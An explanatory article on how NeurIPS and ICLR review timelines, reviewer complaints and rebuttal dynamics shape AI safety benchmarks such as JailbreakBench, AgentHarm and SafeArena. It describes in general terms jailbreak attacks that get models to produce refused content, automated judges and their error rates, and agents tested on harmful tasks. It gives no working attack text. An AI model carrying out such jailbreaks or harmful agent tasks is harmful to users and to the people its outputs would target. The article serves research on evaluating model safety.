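# How conference review cycles shape what AI safety benchmarks measure

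## Safety benchmarks and the conference calendar

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how safely AI models behave. Some benchmarks test whether a chatbot will help with fraud or malware. Others test whether an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to complete tasks, will carry out a harmful assignment. Researchers cite the scores to argue that one model is safer than another or that a defence works.

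Researchers formally publish many of these benchmarks as papers at machine-learning conferences, which fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Two of the largest are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors submit by a deadline, anonymous reviewers assess the paper, the authors get a short period to reply, and senior reviewers called area chairs weigh the result. This process very likely affects what benchmarks test and which models they include. Researchers have done large studies of peer review and large surveys of safety benchmarks, but nobody seems to have measured how peer review affects the benchmarks, so claims about the link are inferred from rules, dates and individual cases.

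### The parts of a benchmark

JailbreakBench, for example, measures jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2024. An early version of the paper, which they described as a "version 0" attempt at a common standard, set out each component of the benchmark.

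The benchmark contains 100 misuse behaviours, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The categories include malware and fraud, as well as less common topics such as government decision-making. The team wrote 55 of the behaviours, took 27 from a 2023 competition whose data later went into a benchmark called HarmBench, and took 18 from AdvBench, an older set of more than 500. They were selective with AdvBench because one of its items asks for a music video, which a text model cannot make, and several dozen are essentially the same request about bombs. They stopped at 100 so that other researchers could test new attacks quickly.

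JailbreakBench began with four target models, the systems under test. Anyone can download Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, while OpenAI offers GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 only through its own service. All four ran with randomness turned off and a default limit of 150 tokens (word fragments) per answer.

JailbreakBench needs attacks, unlike benchmarks that put the harmful request directly to the model. Its early version had three: a method that automatically optimises a string of text, a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and a hand-written template that had circulated online. The team also tested two defences, each a layer of software around the model.

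A judge, which can be a model, a rule or a person, then decides whether a response counts as harmful. The JailbreakBench judge takes a request and a response and returns true or false. To choose one, the team had three experts label 100 prompt-and-response pairs and compared six automatic judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, on 88% of pairs, but the team chose Llama Guard, an open model that agreed on 76%. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless responses, against 16% for GPT-4, but it missed 47% of the responses the experts considered jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues accepted that this might lower success rates for every attack, and argued that a closed judge costs money to query and can change without notice.

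The resulting score, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. The rewriting attack succeeded on 82% of behaviours against Vicuna, 50% against GPT-4 and 4% against Llama-2. The optimised-text attack did worse than earlier papers had reported, which the team attributed mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. The same attack can therefore look strong or weak depending on the behaviours tested and the judge. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem across 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022. Their scoring systems lacked criteria specific to each harmful request, so their conclusions about how well attacks worked were misleading.

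A reviewer can question any of these choices. When the question arrives matters too, because by then the authors have usually built the benchmark.

### One review cycle

The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, which published JailbreakBench under an earlier name, has a typical timetable for 2026. The call for papers sets the submission and decision dates (NeurIPS, 2026), and the reviewing guidelines describe the steps in between (NeurIPS, 2026).

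| Date in 2026 | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| 6 May | Deadline for the full paper and all supplementary material |
| 29 May to 25 June | Reviewers write their reviews |
| 6 to 20 July | Emergency reviewing |
| 22 July | Authors see the reviews |
| 22 to 27 July | Authors write their replies |
| 27 July to 3 August | Authors, reviewers and area chairs discuss the paper |
| 3 to 10 August | Reviewers and area chairs continue without the authors |
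| 10 to 17 August | Area chairs write their summary reviews |
| 24 September | Authors learn the decision |
| December | Conference |

The decision comes 141 days after submission. Authors wait 77 days for the reviews, have 12 days to read them, reply and discuss, and then wait another 52 days for the decision.

Most of a benchmark has to exist before review begins. NeurIPS requires new datasets to be online, documented and open to reviewers at submission, and requires the same of code when the main contribution is something reusable, such as a benchmark suite. A submission that doesn't meet this requirement risks desk rejection, which is rejection without review. The team must also have worked out which claims its evaluation supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. By submission on 6 May, the team has therefore written the items, set up the judge and put the main results in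 the tables.

Authors have fewer ways to change a paper after submitting it. Under the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), they may not upload a revised paper during the reply period, but their rebuttal (the written reply to a review) may contain new results. If the paper is accepted, they prepare a final, camera-ready version, which the organisers expect them to update in response to the reviews. A model released on 7 May can enter the paper only through the rebuttal or the camera-ready version. If the authors use neither to add a newer model, the newest model in the benchmark is at least seven months old when they present it in December.

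### How many papers, and which records are public

Benchmark papers pass through this process along with thousands of others. Paper Copilot, a website that archives conference reviews, gives these figures for ICLR:

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Share of all submissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 7,304 | 2,260 | 30.9% |
| 2025 | 11,672 | 3,703 | 31.7% |
| 2026 | 19,814 | 5,340 | 27.0% |

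The shares in the last column somewhat understate ICLR's acceptance rate because the total includes withdrawn papers. In 2026, about a quarter of the papers were withdrawn. Of the papers that stayed in until a decision, 39% were accepted. These figures don't separate out safety benchmarks, whose acceptance rate could be higher or lower.

ICLR's growth goes back to at least 2017, when it received 490 submissions, according to *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025), the research paper behind the website. The number of area chairs rose from 31 that year to 823 in 2025, so the load per chair fell slightly, from about 16 papers to about 14. But many more people now apply the standards, and a benchmark team has little way of knowing which of them will handle its paper.

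Readers can check what reviewers asked for on OpenReview, the website both conferences use for reviewing. ICLR publishes the reviews of accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers become public only if the papers' authors opt in within two weeks of the decision.

Few papers rejected from NeurIPS become public. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 5,526 papers, of which 5,275 were accepted and 251 were rejected. The conference received 21,575 submissions that year, so the list includes fewer than 2% of the papers that did not get in. Those 251 are probably unusual, since their authors were willing to be publicly named on a rejected paper.

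Even the ICLR record is incomplete, because OpenReview overwrites the old score when a reviewer changes it during the discussion. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by saving dated copies of the scores during the 2024 and 2025 discussions. For earlier years, a reader who finds a high score next to a favourable review may be unable to tell whether the reviewer liked the paper from the start or changed their mind after the authors' reply.

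### Anticipation, revision and selection

Conference review can affect a benchmark in three ways. Authors may design it for the reviews they expect (anticipation), they may change it in response to the reviews they get (revision), or the conference may accept some kinds of benchmark more readily than others (selection). The distinction matters because, if selection is at work, advice to authors about answering reviewers will do little to change what the field measures.

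Conference review can influence a benchmark before submission, if a team designs it to satisfy the reviewers it anticipates. A team preparing for the 2026 track could read in the guidelines that NeurIPS asks reviewers whether another team could re-run the benchmark from the paper. That gives the team a reason to pick an open judge over a more accurate closed one. Chao and colleagues made this choice in 2024 when they picked Llama Guard over GPT-4, but they cited cost and reproducibility, which are good reasons with or without a conference, and did not mention reviewers. Anticipation is hard to detect because it happens before anyone submits anything and often leads to the same choices as sound practice. Dated drafts or interviews with authors could reveal it, as could a change of rules. In 2026 NeurIPS asked dataset authors to fill in "Responsible AI" fields, such as known biases and intended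 use, in a standard machine-readable file. If dataset authors began to document such things in that year and not before, the rule would be the likely cause.

Tracing how a benchmark paper changed during review requires the submitted text, the reviews, the replies and the final text, in date order. For example, a reviewer who doubts an automatic judge might ask for a comparison with human labels. The authors might then label a sample, report the agreement in their rebuttal and add it to the camera-ready version. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, would be a good case to examine because ICLR accepted it for its 2025 conference and makes its reviews public. The paper also has a preprint (a public version outside the conference's system), which was posted on 11 October 2024 and updated on 18 April 2025.

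Comparing two versions of a preprint without the reviews could overstate the influence of peer review, because preprints also change for other reasons. Chao and colleagues, for example, corrected their JailbreakBench preprint, which had stated that HarmBench did not include its jailbreak prompts. The HarmBench team had released them after publishing their paper. The footnote on the correction gives no sign that a conference reviewer was involved, and a reader or the HarmBench team could just as well have pointed out the error. Chao and colleagues also presented JailbreakBench at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, where they could also have received comments.

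Selection by reviewers can affect which kinds of benchmarks get published even if no team changes its design. For example, one team might submit 100 short prompts with an automatic score for 20 models, and another a slow study in which experts read long conversations with three models. If reviewers tend to complain that three models are too few, benchmarks like the first will be published more often. To detect this effect, a researcher would have to code both accepted and rejected benchmarks for the same features and see which features go with acceptance, while allowing for differences in quality. Such a study is possible with ICLR's records but not with NeurIPS's.

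Yang and colleagues grouped ICLR papers by average review score and measured how unpredictable the outcome was within each group. Their measure was entropy, which is zero when all papers with similar scores get the same outcome and rises as outcomes diverge. Unpredictability had tended to rise with the number of submissions, but in 2025 it fell well below that trend, which they interpret as area chairs relying more heavily on the average score. If they are right, a design choice that irritates reviewers enough to lower the average now affects acceptance more directly than it used to. However, the result covers one year and papers on all subjects, so it doesn't establish that benchmark papers follow the same pattern.

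Accepted papers alone cannot separate the three effects, and some invented numbers make it clear why. Suppose that 100 teams submit safety benchmarks, that the conference accepts 30, and that 24 of those 30 check their judge against human labels. Suppose also that without any thought of review, 40 of the 100 teams would have included such a check. Each effect, acting by itself, could produce the 24:

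| Effect | Submissions with a human check | Accepted papers that had it when submitted | Accepted papers that have it when published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipation | 80 of 100 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Revision | 40 of 100 | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Selection | 40 of 100 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The proceedings show only the last column, which is the same in every row. Comparing the submitted and published versions of accepted papers would distinguish revision from anticipation and selection. Distinguishing anticipation from selection also requires the rejected papers.

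In practice, the effects of revision and selection can combine. A team that can afford to run a reviewer's extra experiment in July may be accepted because of it, while a team that can't afford it is rejected. Rejected authors can also revise and submit to the next conference, so a paper recorded as a rejection in one archive may appear as an acceptance in another.

Anticipation is still the hardest to measure, even with complete records. The example assumes that 40 teams would have checked their judge anyway, and no archive contains that number. If 80 of 100 real submissions included a human check, the teams might have added it because they feared the reviewers or because they thought a judge needs checking. Benchmarks never intended for a conference would offer a rough comparison, but the companies and government institutes that release them have different budgets and aims from academic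 teams, and those differences could explain a gap between the two groups just as easily as peer review could.

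## What reviewers ask of a benchmark paper

The best evidence of what reviewers object to comes from studies that pool thousands of ICLR reviews on all subjects. These studies don't report what reviewers asked of AgentHarm, JailbreakBench or any other individual safety benchmark, so any link between a common complaint and a change in a benchmark is an inference.

### Complaints and scores at ICLR

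In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues collected more than 74,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and 2025. They had GPT-4o label the weaknesses and strengths that reviewers mentioned for 4,000 of the papers.

The model used a list of ten main categories, each with subcategories. "Experiments and evaluation" included weak baselines, unfair comparisons, poorly justified metrics and a lack of human evaluation where the paper needed it. "Data" included poor documentation and missing figures on how often human labellers agreed.

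Kargaran and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict each reviewer's score from these labels and the review's length. They used the scores reviewers gave before the authors replied, and sorted them into four groups: 1 or 3, 5, 6, and 8 or 10. The weights below are average absolute coefficients, so a larger weight means the feature did more to distinguish the groups.

| Feature of the review | Weight as a weakness | Weight as a strength |
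| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty and contribution | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Length of the section | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Methodology and technical soundness | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Motivation | 0.20 | – |
| Writing and presentation | – | 0.23 |
| Results | – | 0.19 |

A dash means that the feature was not among the eleven with the largest weights.

Complaints about novelty had the largest weight. Reviewers most often wrote that a paper overlapped with earlier work, lacked originality or made no clear contribution. Their most common complaints about experiments were weak or missing baselines, too few datasets or a limited domain, missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and problems with reproducibility. In a review of a safety benchmark, a complaint about baselines could mean that the reviewer wants more models, stronger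 attacks or a comparison with older benchmarks.

Complaints about novelty and experiments had more weight than praise for the same things. If benchmark papers follow this pattern, a team may gain more by closing an obvious gap than by doing one thing exceptionally well. A reviewer can spot a missing model in a table much faster than a careless label in a dataset.

But the regression predicted scores poorly. Its macro-F1 was 0.49, on an accuracy measure that weights each score group equally and reaches 1 for perfect predictions. A version that used only word counts reached 0.43, so knowing what reviewers complained about added fairly little to knowing how much they wrote. Reviewers wrote an average of 206 words on the weaknesses of rejected papers, compared with 168 for papers that ICLR selected for talks.

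Because the weights are absolute values, they don't show whether a feature goes with higher or lower scores. Kargaran and colleagues found separately that low-scoring reviews often mention weak baselines and limited datasets, so the direction is fairly clear for experiments. They describe their results as correlational, however, and the cause is unclear. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for some other reason may list missing baselines because they are easy to name, in which case adding them would not raise the score much.

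The labels also have weaknesses. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 84% of the time, but Kargaran and colleagues appear to have measured this on the ten papers they used to choose the prompt, so the figure is probably too high. They also told the model to use an existing category even for a connection of "as little as 1%", so an objection specific to benchmarks, such as that the judge fails on one kind of answer, could easily have ended up in a general category.

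None of the eleven features is a complaint about data, although data are often the main contribution of a benchmark paper. This may only be because most ICLR papers propose a method or a theory, so a complaint that matters a great deal for a small minority of papers would barely show up in a regression on all of them.

According to *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), a dataset can pair the text of a review from before the authors' reply with the score from after it. This common problem probably did not affect the study by Kargaran and colleagues, who had saved the scores when ICLR released the reviews.

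### What goes with acceptance

In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) studied the final decisions on 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted 44% of the papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material, and 33% of those that did not. This gap may exist because careful teams are more likely both to release code and to do good research. It probably matters less among benchmark papers, because nearly all of them have to release data to be useful.

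The results on tables and references bear more directly on benchmark design. Among 2025 submissions, papers with more tables received higher scores for contribution. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty separately, and papers with more tables did better on empirical novelty but worse on technical novelty. Papers that cited more work from the previous two years also did better on empirical novelty. A benchmark team that adds models and compares its work with last year's benchmarks will tend to have more tables and newer references. These correlations don't show whether reviewers reward the tables or the work behind them.

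Jung and colleagues also found signs that one unhappy reviewer can get a paper rejected. Among papers with an average score above 6, reviewers disagreed more about the rejected ones than about the accepted ones. Among papers averaging between 5 and 6, ICLR accepted 19% of those with mostly negative comments, compared with 33% of those with mostly neutral comments.

Most ICLR papers have four reviewers. If each of them names a different missing model or attack, the authors have a reason to add all four. A benchmark could grow quite large this way even if no reviewer asked for a large one.

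Papers with the same score also have different chances of acceptance in different research areas. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by their titles and abstracts. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, ICLR accepted 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful.

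That eightfold ratio is the largest Xu and colleagues found, and it combines years in which the same score meant different things. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Knowing a paper's topic still improved their predictions of acceptance after they accounted for score and year. They don't conclude that some areas are treated unfairly, since papers with equal scores may differ in quality and area chairs may know things the scores don't reflect.

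None of these findings is specific to safety benchmarks. Kargaran et al. and Jung et al. pooled all subject areas in their main analyses, and Xu et al. don't separate out the safety papers in ICLR's Datasets and Benchmarks area. Submissions to that area rose by 459% between 2024 and 2026, compared with about 160% for the whole conference. The area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points, but Xu et al. found no correlation across ICLR's areas between growth in submissions and change in acceptance rate.

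Faster growth in benchmark papers may still make reviewers harder to impress, because a reviewer who sees five times as many has more to compare each one with. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not establish, that reviewers judge novelty against the other work they see.

In 2025 ICLR accepted 42% of 72 papers on using language models as judges, well above its average of 32%. In 2026 it accepted 29% of 230 such papers, almost exactly that year's average. The topic covers far more than safety, but a safety benchmark paper whose main selling point was a new automatic judge may have been more likely to be accepted in 2025 than in 2026.

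These figures may not apply to NeurIPS. Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis for NeurIPS 2024, but too few rejected papers had public reviews for them to draw a conclusion.

### More models and more attacks

A reviewer's request could change a benchmark. Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots help scammers who pose as a bank. The team writes 100 prompts, gives them to three models, and pays three fraud investigators to read every answer, at five minutes per answer. One reviewer says that three models are too few and asks for 20. Another asks how the models behave under five known attacks.

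| Design | Answers to judge | Expert readings | Hours of expert time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 models, plain requests | 300 | 900 | 75 |
| 20 models, plain requests | 2,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| 20 models, five attacks each | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

The original design takes each investigator about three working days. With 20 models and five attacks, it would take each of them about five months.

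Both reviewers have a good point. With three models, the team can't tell whether a weakness is common or specific to one developer's models, and it has little chance of learning whether newer models do better. Testing only plain requests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that refuses a blunt question may answer a disguised one. And if the team had tested only one attack, a developer could have trained a model to resist only that attack.

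Comparisons also expose weak claims. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) observes that most papers proposing a jailbreak call it highly effective, often reporting success rates near 100%, and argues that exaggeration is probably more common than not. It attributes this to the lack of a standard, high-quality benchmark, which left each team to build its own test. Reviewers can make such exaggeration much harder by asking a team to run older attacks on the same requests and score them with the same judge.

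This matters even more when a benchmark includes its creators' own methods. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a framework for testing jailbreaks, combines 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 evaluation methods, including one attack and one evaluation method that its creators developed. Because the framework includes 18 other attacks, they can't easily make their own look strong by comparing it only with a weak one.

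But the scale also limits how much attention anyone can give to each result. Pairing every one of those attacks with every defence on a single model would give 551 combinations. With 100 requests per combination, that makes 55,100 answers, and more than a million verdicts if all 19 evaluation methods scored every answer. People could read only a tiny sample of these.

Adding more attacks can also mean running weaker versions of each. The easiest attacks to add have public code that runs unattended. A specialist who spends a week adapting an attack to one model may learn more about that model's worst behaviour, but the team can't do that for 20 models. Kargaran and colleagues list a related complaint about authors who tune their own method but not the others. A team that adds five attacks in a hurry is likely to run them on default settings.

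The rebuttal deadline favours work that a computer can do quickly. For the main track of its 2024 conference, NeurIPS released reviews on 30 July and gave authors until 6 August to write rebuttals (NeurIPS, 2024). In that week the team in the example could probably run 17 more models, but it could not find another 425 hours of investigators' time. A request for more models is therefore easier to satisfy than one for better labels, regardless of which would improve the benchmark more.

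A team can refuse, arguing that three models are enough for its claim or that the investigators' detailed reading is the point of the study. Given what Jung and colleagues found about divided reviewers, refusing may be risky for a paper near the borderline.

### An automatic judge

A benchmark can end up with an automatic judge even if nobody asks for one, because a team with 10,000 answers to score has little choice. The team might still label a sample of 300 to check the judge. This takes the same 75 hours as the original study but covers 3% of the answers.

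With an automatic judge, other researchers can apply the same rule to a model that comes out next year without hiring the same investigators or training new ones. Human labellers get tired, disagree with each other, and may find the material distressing. For a benchmark that many teams will reuse, a cheap judge that anyone can run may be worth some loss of accuracy.

That loss can distort the results, however. Suppose a judge with Llama Guard's error rates from JailbreakBench (47% of jailbreaks missed, 7% of harmless answers flagged) scores two attacks, one that really succeeds half the time and one that succeeds a tenth of the time:

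| True success rate | Successes the judge catches | Harmless answers it wrongly counts | Reported success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 26.5% | 3.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 11.6% |

The stronger attack still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 18. More than half of the weaker attack's reported successes are judging errors. The ranking could reverse if the judge made more errors on one attack than on the other, for example because one attack produces answers written as a story.

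Expert readers can also assess things that a yes-or-no judge does not. A fraud investigator might notice that a chatbot's script for a fake bank call sounds convincing but would fail at the first security question. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would count that script as a success. *AgentHarm* partly addresses this by scoring both whether an agent refuses and whether it stays capable enough to carry out the harmful task. A team can therefore automate its scoring and still measure more than compliance, if it can specify in advance what competent harmful work looks like.

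Reviewers don't always push towards automation. The list that Kargaran and colleagues used includes missing human evaluation, poorly justified metrics and missing agreement between labellers, and each of these complaints would favour expert labelling. Kargaran and colleagues don't name any of them among the most frequent complaints in the two categories with the largest weights. This is weak evidence, since human evaluation is irrelevant to many ICLR papers, and reviewers of safety benchmarks may often complain about its absence.

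When a reviewer asks for both 20 models and human evaluation, the two requests conflict, and the obvious compromise is to have people label a sample of the answers. This works well if the sample includes every attack and every type of answer, but badly if the team draws 300 answers at random and most are plain refusals, which any judge can recognise.

### More harm categories

A reviewer might also object that bank fraud is too narrow a domain. The team could respond by covering ten kinds of harm, from malware to harassment. If it keeps to 100 requests, only ten will be about bank fraud.

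Ten requests give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers requests for any single kind of harm. If a model answers five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 24% to 76%, assuming the requests are a random sample of their kind. With the same 50% result, the interval narrows to about 37% to 63% for 50 requests and 40% to 60% for 100. The overall score remains as precise as before, but the team can no longer say much about the threat it set out to study.

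Published benchmarks differ a good deal in how many tasks they have per category. AgentHarm has 110 tasks in 11 categories, an average of ten per category, which matches JailbreakBench. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents that operate websites will carry out harmful tasks. It has 250 harmful tasks in five categories, an average of 50 per category. It also has 250 safe tasks, which help show whether an agent that fails at a harmful task is refusing or is just bad at using websites.

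The similar proportions of AgentHarm and JailbreakBench are weak evidence that reviewers influenced their design. Maksym Andriushchenko co-wrote both papers, and researchers often reuse a design that worked in an earlier project.

The team also needs a different specialist for almost every category it adds, because fraud investigators can tell whether a fake bank call would work but can't assess malware. If it can't afford these specialists, it will probably fall back on general criteria, such as whether the answer gives specific instructions. GuidedBench found this kind of scoring misleading.

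Reviewers have a strong reason to want breadth, because it guards against cherry-picked examples. A team with a new attack could, without meaning to deceive, collect requests on which the attack happens to work. A developer could publish a benchmark full of malware requests because its model handles them well. Including equal numbers of requests from ten categories makes this harder, and it can reveal that a model which refuses one kind of request readily answers another.

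The protection is better when the list of categories comes from outside the team. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) argued that existing benchmarks cover only a handful of illegal activities and have no basis in law. They based their own benchmark, LJ-Bench, on the Model Penal Code, an influential reference for US criminal law, and filled in the details from Californian law. Readers can therefore check its categories against a published legal text. However, a benchmark built on crimes has no obvious place for conduct that is harmful but legal, such as many forms of emotional manipulation. The team also still chooses the individual requests.

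A team can sometimes answer a complaint about breadth by narrowing its claim. Reviewers have much less reason to call the bank-fraud benchmark too narrow if its title describes it as a test of bank fraud rather than chatbot safety. The team can keep the 100 requests and the investigators, but a reviewer may then ask whether the subject is important enough.

### A claim of novelty

Complaints about novelty had the largest weight at ICLR, so a benchmark team has good reason to work out early what its benchmark does that no other does. Teams usually list the existing benchmarks, compare their features, and look for a missing combination, which can then determine the design.

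Sometimes the feature is coverage. Tseng and colleagues call LJ-Bench the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind, and *TeleAI-Safety* presents its broad collection of attacks, defences and evaluation methods as a remedy for the imbalance in earlier frameworks. Each team that competes on coverage has to exceed the previous benchmark's numbers.

Broader coverage is only one way for a benchmark to be new. AgentHarm moved from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks in several steps, and SafeArena concentrated on agents that use websites. A benchmark for a narrow threat that nobody has measured is also new. The bank-fraud team could reasonably claim novelty for its original design, so pressure for novelty may protect a narrow benchmark from the demand for more categories.

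Even when the search for novelty is tiresome for authors, it makes them read earlier benchmarks and discourages them from publishing the same requests under a new name. It may also bring a neglected risk to researchers' attention.

Maintenance of existing benchmarks suffers as a result. Suppose the bank-fraud team found that an older fraud benchmark was mostly sound, but that 15 of its 100 requests were ambiguous and its judge was out of date. Fixing these faults and running the benchmark on new models might be the most useful thing the team could do, because readers could then compare this year's results with earlier ones. But it would also invite the complaint that the work overlaps with prior work. A new benchmark avoids that complaint, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

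Reuse doesn't rule out publication, however. NeurIPS accepted JailbreakBench even though nearly half of its behaviours were reused. Chao and colleagues listed the lack of a clear standard for evaluating jailbreaks among the problems they wanted to solve, so a common procedure was itself the contribution. This approach is probably harder for the second or third team that offers a common standard.

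Reviewers can also object to excessive claims of novelty, which have their own entry in the list that Kargaran and colleagues used. Tur and colleagues may have retreated from such a claim in *SafeArena*. The preprint calls it "the first benchmark to focus on" the deliberate misuse of web agents, while the abstract of the version at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning calls it "a benchmark focused on" the same thing. A reviewer may have challenged the word "first", but the team could also have come across an earlier benchmark themselves or just preferred a more modest sentence. The abstract doesn't give the reason, and there is no sign that the tasks changed along with the description.

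The first submitted draft could help settle such cases, but it may be hard to find. Kargaran and colleagues say OpenReview keeps older versions of ICLR papers, but *From peer review nuances to best practices* reports that the revision history doesn't contain the initial drafts for ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, and that later revisions may have overwritten them.

The second version of the *AgentHarm* preprint appeared on 14 October 2024, one day before ICLR's reviewers began writing their reviews. Comparing it with the April 2025 version would show most of what changed in the paper during review.

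## What can change during the rebuttal period

Conferences differ in what they let authors do after reading their reviews. The NeurIPS 2026 timetable set aside only the first five of the authors' 12 days for rebuttals, but NeurIPS (2026) explained in its July newsletter that authors could post replies, including new results, until 3 August. ICLR gives authors more freedom. Its 2027 guidelines let them upload revised versions from 29 October to 11 November and allow a tenth page of main text for new results, though reviewers and area chairs may ignore changes that depart significantly from the original paper.

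Some conferences allow much less. During its 2025 discussion, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) did not let authors revise their papers and let them link only to figures, tables, proofs or code. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) was stricter. In its 2025 *instruction for rebuttal*, the organisers limited authors to one page, barred new experimental results and said authors could ignore requests for them. A benchmark team at CoRL therefore couldn't add results for another model before the decision, whereas ICLR lets teams add several models to the main table.

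### How often scores change

ICLR also has the best data on how scores change. Kargaran and colleagues compared the first-round scores they had saved with the final scores, for a total of 73,231 pairs.

| ICLR | Score pairs | Unchanged | Raised | Lowered | Papers whose average rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 26,878 | 81% | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| 2025 | 46,353 | 75% | 23% | 1% | 51% |

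Most reviewers kept their score, and those who changed it nearly always raised it. Because a typical paper has four reviews, the average score rose for about half the papers in 2025, even though a fairly small share of individual scores did.

The most common change was from 5, marginally below ICLR's acceptance threshold in those years, to 6, marginally above it. The next most common were 6 to 8 and then 3 to 5. *From peer review nuances to best practices* reports a similar pattern for reviews scored in half-points, where 65.6% of half-point changes occurred at boundaries that could affect the recommendation.

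ICLR accepted 56% of the 2025 papers whose average score rose and only 8% of those whose average stayed the same. This gap overstates how much a rise helps, because the papers whose scores rose also started higher (an average of 5.21, against 4.30).

A higher score also helps a paper only if it moves the paper ahead of others, because ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions however high scores are overall. Kargaran and colleagues ranked papers by average score before and after the rebuttal period, and nearly 20% of those that started in the top 30% dropped out of it. Rank is only a proxy for acceptance, because area chairs consider more than the average score. Still, the result suggests that the rebuttal period could affect about one accepted paper in five.

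*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analysed the same archive but left out withdrawn papers, whose scores rarely change. Among papers that received a decision, 77% of scores stayed the same in 2024 and 69% in 2025.

About three in ten of these papers had one review at least two points below all the others. In 2025, that reviewer raised the score in 49% of cases. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers where that happened and 19% of those where it didn't. It is unclear from the records whether the higher score led to the acceptance or the reviewer raised it once the decision was fairly clear. Even so, if the low-scoring reviewer of a benchmark paper wants more models tested, its authors have an obvious reason to spend the rebuttal period testing them.

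Scores don't rise like this at every conference. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, studied 3,870 reviews from the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2018 conference on language technology. Reviewers raised 245 scores and lowered 248. According to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), which cites a later analysis, the changes probably affected the acceptance of only 6.6% of papers. ICLR's longer, public discussion may make reviewers more willing to raise a score, but the two conferences also differ in field, year and rating scale.

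### How much a reply can achieve

Kargaran and colleagues repeated their labelling and regression on the authors' replies to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, while vague defences were associated with unchanged ones. However, a score that rises after a reply may have risen for some other reason.

| Feature | Coefficient for a rise | Spread over ten runs |
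| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer's initial score | −1.01 | 0.03 |
| Average score from the other reviewers | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Vague defence | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Clarification backed by evidence | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Scores given before the rebuttal had much larger coefficients than the authors' rebuttal strategies, and the strategy estimates varied a lot between runs. Simply agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer did almost as well as presenting evidence, so the common advice to write "evidence-backed" replies has less support than it seems to.

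Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, tried to separate how well the initial reviews predict score changes from how much the rebuttal exchange adds. They measured their predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen review whose score moved above one whose score did not, so guessing gives 0.5. For 6,705 reviews where authors and reviewers had engaged with each other, the structure of the initial reviews gave an AUC of 0.747. Adding the exchange raised it to 0.804.

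Replying could help more than this small gain suggests, because every review in the test had an exchange, so the test compared different replies rather than replying with staying silent. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the same study's finding that reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when authors replied and 2.7% when they didn't. But authors with hopeless reviews often don't reply, so the tenfold difference probably overstates the benefit of replying.

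Louis and colleagues also had a language model read each review with the score removed and estimate what the score should be. When the text sounded more favourable than the actual score, reviewers later raised the score 31.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% when it sounded less favourable. Some reviewers may therefore raise a score because it was too low for what they had written, with the reply only prompting them to do so. Most of the reliable signals in the exchanges were of rebuttals failing, so a bad reply may more easily prevent a likely increase than a good reply can bring about an unlikely one.

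Reviewers also influence each other. Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for almost any team to have run a new experiment. Area chairs often encourage disagreeing reviewers to reach a consensus.

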